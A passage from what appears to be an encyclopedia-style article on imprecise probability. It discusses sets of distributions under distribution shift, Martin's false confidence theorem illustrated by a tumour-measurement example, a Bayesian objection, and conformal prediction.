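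Someone also has to choose the set. Fröhlich and Williamson show that combining several risk measures by a supposedly objective rule does not avoid that choice, because there are essentially as many legitimate rules as there are risk measures. The reply is that using one distribution is also a choice, and a more extreme one. If portable scans make up 40% of the scans at the second hospital, the error rate is 20%. The hospital would have expected at most 15% if it had allowed for a share of up to 30%, but only 0.5% if it had relied on the old distribution. However, enlarging the set to be safe may make the bound too weak to guide any choice.

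### Whether a precise forecast can be valid

The statistician Ryan Martin argues that precision also has a drawback. Martin calls degrees of belief valid if they are seldom high for a false hypothesis. In one version of this requirement, the chance that a false hypothesis receives a belief of at least 1 − α must be no more than α. According to the "false confidence theorem", which Martin extends from statistical inference to prediction, no precise probability distribution based on data can meet such a requirement for every hypothesis.

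Suppose a tumour is exactly 20 mm across, and a scan measures it with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1 mm. A common way to express the result is a normal distribution centred on the measurement, with the same standard deviation. Whatever the measurement, this distribution gives a probability of at most 0.8% to the interval between 19.99 and 20.01 mm, and so at least 99.2% to the false hypothesis that the diameter lies outside it. Under validity, this could happen for at most 0.8% of measurements.

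A range of probabilities can avoid the problem. The plausibility of a possible diameter is the chance, if that diameter is the true one, of a measurement at least as far from it as the one observed. The upper probability of a hypothesis is the highest plausibility of any diameter it allows, and its lower probability is 1 minus the upper probability of its opposite. If the measurement is 20.5 mm, the false hypothesis has a lower probability of only 38%. The plausibility of the true diameter is below α with probability α, so the lower probability of a false hypothesis exceeds 1 − α with probability at most α.

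A Bayesian can object that nobody would pick this hypothesis without already knowing the answer. If diameters vary between patients as the prior describes, few fall within any given interval 0.02 mm wide, and a belief of 99.2% that a tumour's diameter lies outside it is about right on average. The disagreement is over whether a guarantee should hold for each fixed true value or on average over a prior. Martin's argument is a reason to report ranges, but not to reject Kolmogorov's axioms, because validity is calculated using an ordinary probability distribution for the measurement error.

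Martin notes that conformal prediction can easily supply valid ranges, but distribution shift breaks its usual guarantee, so reporting ranges does not by itself protect the second hospital.
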